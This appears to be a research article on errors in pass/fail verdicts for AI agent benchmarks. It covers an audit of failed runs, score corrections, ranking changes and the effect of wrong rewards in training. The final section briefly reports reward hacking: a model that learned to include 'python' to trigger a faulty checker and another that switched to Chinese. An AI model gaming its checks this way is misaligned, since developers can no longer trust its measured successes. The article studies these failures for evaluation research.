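
The runs came from five public benchmarks in which agents use websites or desktop programs. Each labeller chose one of four verdicts: agent failure, wrongly failed run, broken task or unclear. A run counted as an agent failure only if a human grader would reject it too. A task counted as broken if its instruction was impossible, its reference answer was out of date, or the environment blocked the agent.

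GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The 104 included every run on which the models had disagreed, either about the verdict or about the kind of mistake the agent made, and 30 on which they had agreed. If the two groups agreed on a run, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided the label. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given them.

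By these final labels, 23 of the 150 fail verdicts were wrong. That is 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Wrongly failed | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
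| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate for different reasons. WebArena's checker rejected correct answers, such as an agent's list of book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench runs agents on the open web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

On the 104 runs that all four labellers reviewed, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group 13.5%, and the other human group 20.2%. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it leaves out this disagreement between labellers. Replacing Claude's labels with those of the human group with the 20.2% rate would add 13 wrong verdicts, or 8.7 percentage points over the whole audit, if the labels on the other 46 runs stayed the same.

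Two labellers can report the same rate and still disagree about individual runs. GPT-5.5 and one human group both arrived at 13.5%, but kappa between a model and a human group was never above 0.32, so they probably chose many different runs. Kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups, and Fleiss' kappa across all four labellers was 0.36. These figures are probably lower than they would be for an ordinary sample, because the 104 runs included every run the models disagreed on. The kappa of 0.71 between the two models comes from all 150 runs, so it isn't directly comparable.

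Removing the screenshots also led GPT-5.5 to change 12 verdicts and Claude to change 13. GPT-5.5 then found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit based only on text logs would therefore have made the checkers look more accurate than they were.

### From the audit to a score

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 40. If its failures resemble those in the audit, 10.7% of them are wrongly failed runs, which should count as passes, and 4.7% come from broken tasks, which should not count at all. With *P* passes, *F* failures, a wrongly failed share *w* and a broken share *b*,

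corrected score = (*P* + *wF*) / (*P* + *F* − *bF*).

This gives (60 + 4.3) / (100 − 1.9), or about 65.5%. The score would be 63% if both rates were at the low ends of their confidence intervals, and 69% if both were at the high ends.

The audit's average may not apply to a given benchmark. For example, if the sample of 24 is representative, an agent tested on WorkArena would gain nothing. The denominator also matters when comparing audits. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports nine wrongly failed runs out of 168, or 5.4%, but the 168 include successful runs. In the example above, 10.7% of failures is 4.3% of all runs.

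More seriously, the audit looked only at failures, so the correction can only raise a score. If 9% of the agent's 60 passes were undeserved, the corrected score would be back at 60%. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) reports that stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the example agent's score would fall to about 55%.

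The largest correction among these studies, also downwards, was in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, where correcting the labels lowered the combined score of four agents from 94.3% to 65.5%.

### When a correction changes the ranking

If a checker has the same false-positive and false-negative rates for every agent, and the two rates add up to less than 100%, its errors narrow the gaps between the agents' scores but don't change their order. Below that total, the order can change only if the rates differ between agents.

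Suppose agent A passes 60 tasks and agent B passes 58, and none of the tasks is broken. Counting wrongly failed runs as passes puts B ahead if it has at least three more of them than A. B could easily have three more if it often uses typed commands and the checker recognises only changes made through menus, as in the OSWorld task about Chrome's language.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger case on an airline customer-service benchmark. A general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks that involved the airline's database. Only about half of the general agent's runs had been graded, because it often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, and the system stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents, the gap closed.

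The rate of undeserved passes can also vary between agents. The corrections in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points and changed which agents were in the leading group.

Often, though, the scores were too close to support a ranking. Dong et al. divided the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified into tiers of statistically indistinguishable agents. The top tier shrank from 23 agents to five after stricter tests removed undeserved passes. Wrongly failed runs had less effect in their simulations. Neighbouring agents never became distinguishable when 5% to 25% of runs were wrongly failed at the same rate for every agent, and did so in at most 9% of simulations when the rate varied by agent.

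Labels can also change the size of a gap without changing the order. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, scored runs from the web benchmark WebVoyager in three ways:

| Scoring method | GPT-5 | Fara-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own AI judge | 90.6% | 74.6% | 16.0 points |
| New verifier: did the agent act well? | 79.4% | 49.0% | 30.4 points |
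| New verifier: did the user get the result? | 71.0% | 37.9% | 33.1 points |

The middle row doesn't penalise an agent for obstacles outside its control, such as a login wall or a sold-out product. The middle and bottom rows measure different things, so neither is wrong. But quoting only the benchmark's own scores would show half the gap that the new verifier measured in results for the user.

### ARIA's results under other rules

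Azevedo and colleagues published enough counts to recalculate the results of ARIA, their four-agent tester for car touchscreens. The alternative results below aren't in their paper but follow from its figures.

| Rule | Precision | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Published final result | 5/13 (38%) | 5 of 5 |
| The black screen isn't a product bug | 4/13 (31%) | 4 of 4 |
| The black-screen scenario has no verdict | 4/12 (33%) | 4 of 4 |
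| The hidden swipe is a usability bug | 5/13 (38%) | 5 of 7 |
| Four bug verdicts count as errors | 2/9 to 5/9 (22% to 56%) | 2 to 5 of 5 |

The black screen may have come from the test bench, so a strict labeller wouldn't credit ARIA with finding a product bug. A labeller who thinks the black screen made it impossible to judge the feature would leave the scenario out.

Labelling the hidden swipe as a real usability bug raises ARIA's first-pass precision but lowers its final recall. On the first pass, ARIA reported a bug in one of the two swipe scenarios. Under this label that report is correct, so precision rises from 3/13 (23%) to 4/13 (31%). The stronger model later passed both scenarios, so under the same label those passes are missed bugs, and ARIA no longer finds every fault.

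The last row covers the four bug verdicts that Azevedo and colleagues kept after the reruns ended in errors. Counting them as errors leaves nine bug reports. The published figures don't show how many of the four were real faults, but it was at most three, because ARIA found only three real faults on the first pass. Precision is therefore between 2/9 and 5/9.

This choice also determines how ARIA compares with the single agent. The paper reports a tie at 5/13 (38%) only because it kept ARIA's bug verdicts but counted the single agent's two as errors. Keeping the bug verdicts for both designs puts ARIA at 38% and the single agent at 33%. Counting them as errors for both leaves the single agent at 38% and puts ARIA at 22%, 33%, 44% or 56%. With 30 scenarios, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

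### Reporting bounds for unclear cases

A team that can't settle its unclear cases can calculate the result twice, assigning all of them first one way and then the other:

lowest share = clear cases / all cases

highest share = (clear cases + unclear cases) / all cases.

In the audit of 150 failures, 23 verdicts were clearly wrong and five were unclear, so the share of wrong verdicts is between 15.3% and 18.7%. The range is much wider for the 180 bug reports from the study of property-based tests. Developers had not yet ruled on 68 of them, so precision is between 61% and 98%. Leaving out the undecided reports assumes that they are as likely to be valid as the decided ones, which is probably false if developers respond to the most obvious bugs first.

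Bounds also show when a comparison is unsettled. If one agent passes 60 of 100 tasks with 4 unclear, and another passes 57 with 6 unclear, their success rates are 60–64% and 57–63%, so either could be ahead.

The range is narrower if all the unclear cases depend on the same question, such as whether a first-time driver must be able to find the swipe. The team can then publish one result for "yes" and one for "no", applying each answer to every agent. It can ignore combinations in which the requirement applies to one agent but not another.

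These bounds cover only the doubts that labellers recorded. A run that everyone labelled confidently but wrongly stays wrong in both calculations.

### Correcting for known labelling errors

If a team knows how often its labeller makes mistakes, it can correct an overall rate without finding the individual mistakes. Suppose a labeller marks a share *q* of features as defective, while the true share is *t*. The marked features include the defective ones that the labeller catches and the sound ones that it wrongly flags:

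*q* = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

Solving for the true share gives

*t* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening tests. The testing agent with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity failed 27 of 100 features. The formula gives (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10, which matches the true defect rate of 10 in 100.

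*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to success rates from AI judges. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates success rates below 75% and understates those above 75%. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would appear to score 66%, and one with 70% would appear to score 72%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two agents from ten points to six, and applying the formula restores the ten-point gap.

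When the true share of defective features is small, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the testing agent's assumed specificity. If specificity were 75% instead of 80%, the corrected estimate from the same 27 failures would be 3% defective, and if it were 85%, the estimate would be 16%. Checking the agent on 50 sound features would measure its specificity only to within about 11 points. A published correction therefore needs a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the labeller's error rates.

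The formula also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same on the new runs as on the runs where those rates were measured. This assumption often fails when a team compares two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge assess answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points.

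The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For Gemma, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, where 1 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, and dividing by 0.09 greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

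Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the correct labels or have already settled their disagreements, since the formula can't settle them. A team that measured a judge against the stricter human group in the audit would get different error rates, and so a different correction, than a team that used the other group.

### Majority vote, adjudication or every label

A majority vote is an easy way to remove occasional slips. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 97% of the time. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. A vote also makes a 2–1 split over the hidden swipe look as settled as a unanimous decision about a crash.

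The voting rule matters less when labellers rarely disagree. In their review of OSWorld-Verified, Cui and colleagues counted only the 34 runs that both labellers said were wrongly marked as failures. Counting runs that either labeller flagged would give 38 and raise the corrected success rate only from about 65% to about 66%.

Adjudication means re-examining the evidence to decide disputed cases. It suits disputes over missing facts, because an adjudicator can look up a log or find a screenshot that a labeller overlooked. But the adjudicator may instead adopt someone else's opinion. Rosset and colleagues had people label 106 runs, then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and scores and asked whether they agreed. The people changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, and their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The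 researchers, who built the verifier, say it had pointed out failures that the people had missed. Some people may have deferred to it. The study kept the original labels, so readers can see how much changed.

Publishing every label lets readers apply their own rule, which helps most when the dispute is about a requirement. A carmaker that expects drivers to read the manual and a rental company that doesn't could use the same labels and reach different defect rates. A team would still need to choose one rule for its main result, preferably before seeing the scores.

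To let others recalculate the result, a team would need to publish:

- the number of runs with each label for each agent, including "unclear";
- each labeller's verdicts from before any discussion, with a short reason;
- the results of checking a random sample of passes as well as failures;
- the labeller's error rates for each agent, and the number of runs behind them;
- the version of the checker, and the share of runs that it actually graded.

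Liu recommends the last item because the ungraded airline runs looked like ordinary failures in the published scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing the original score beside one that takes the audit into account. It found that removing suspect tasks raised the average score on all five benchmarks where it could make the comparison.

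### What wrong labels teach an agent

Wrong labels do more lasting damage when developers use them to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks and receives a reward for each success. In one common method, developers have the agent attempt the same task several times, then train it to act more as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average.

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, but the checker rejects one of the four. The average reward is 3/8, so the rejected attempt scores 0.375 below average, and training discourages a solution that worked. With a correct verdict, it would have scored 0.5 above average. If the checker rejects all four, every attempt gets the same reward and the agent learns nothing from the task.

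*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors, mostly in mathematics and short programming tasks. Random errors weaken the learning signal by multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the same quantity that appears in the correction formula. Models can often tolerate this. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

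Marking successes as failures slows learning and can lower the final result. In one study, correcting these labels raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. Rewarding failures is usually worse, especially if the agent can learn to trigger the reward. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the model's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Models also adapt to consistent rejections. One began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

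A consistent labelling error could therefore harm a testing agent more than occasional slips. If a labeller always blames an unresponsive button on a misplaced click, the agent gets no reward for reporting unresponsive buttons and may stop reporting them. If the labeller accepts every report of a slow page as a bug, the agent can earn rewards by reporting slow pages. Hu and colleagues warn that training coding agents on task defects as though they were agent errors can similarly corrupt what the agents learn.

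Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet studied the effect of checker errors on training for agents that carry out long tasks. However, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained desktop agents with rewards from an AI judge that saw only the final screenshot. They compared the judge's raw verdicts with rewards corrected by the same formula that adjusts success rates:

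| Benchmark | Before training | Raw rewards | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The judge helped on all three benchmarks even without the correction. The further gain from the correction is harder to explain. For each operating system, the correction gives every accepted run one reward and every rejected run another, so a wrongly rejected run still gets the same reward as a real failure. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling all the rewards shouldn't change what this kind of training favours on average. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the new scale affects training.

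Improving the individual verdicts addresses the problem more directly. In *VeriCUA*, the verifier can explore the computer before judging a run. The paper reports that rewards from this verifier raised the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in four attempts by 3.2 percentage points, and by 5.4 points on unfamiliar tasks involving several applications.

A team can also leave unclear failures out of the training data, so that rewards aren't based on guesses about fault. The agent then gets less practice with ambiguous behaviour, which is where a testing agent most needs good judgement.
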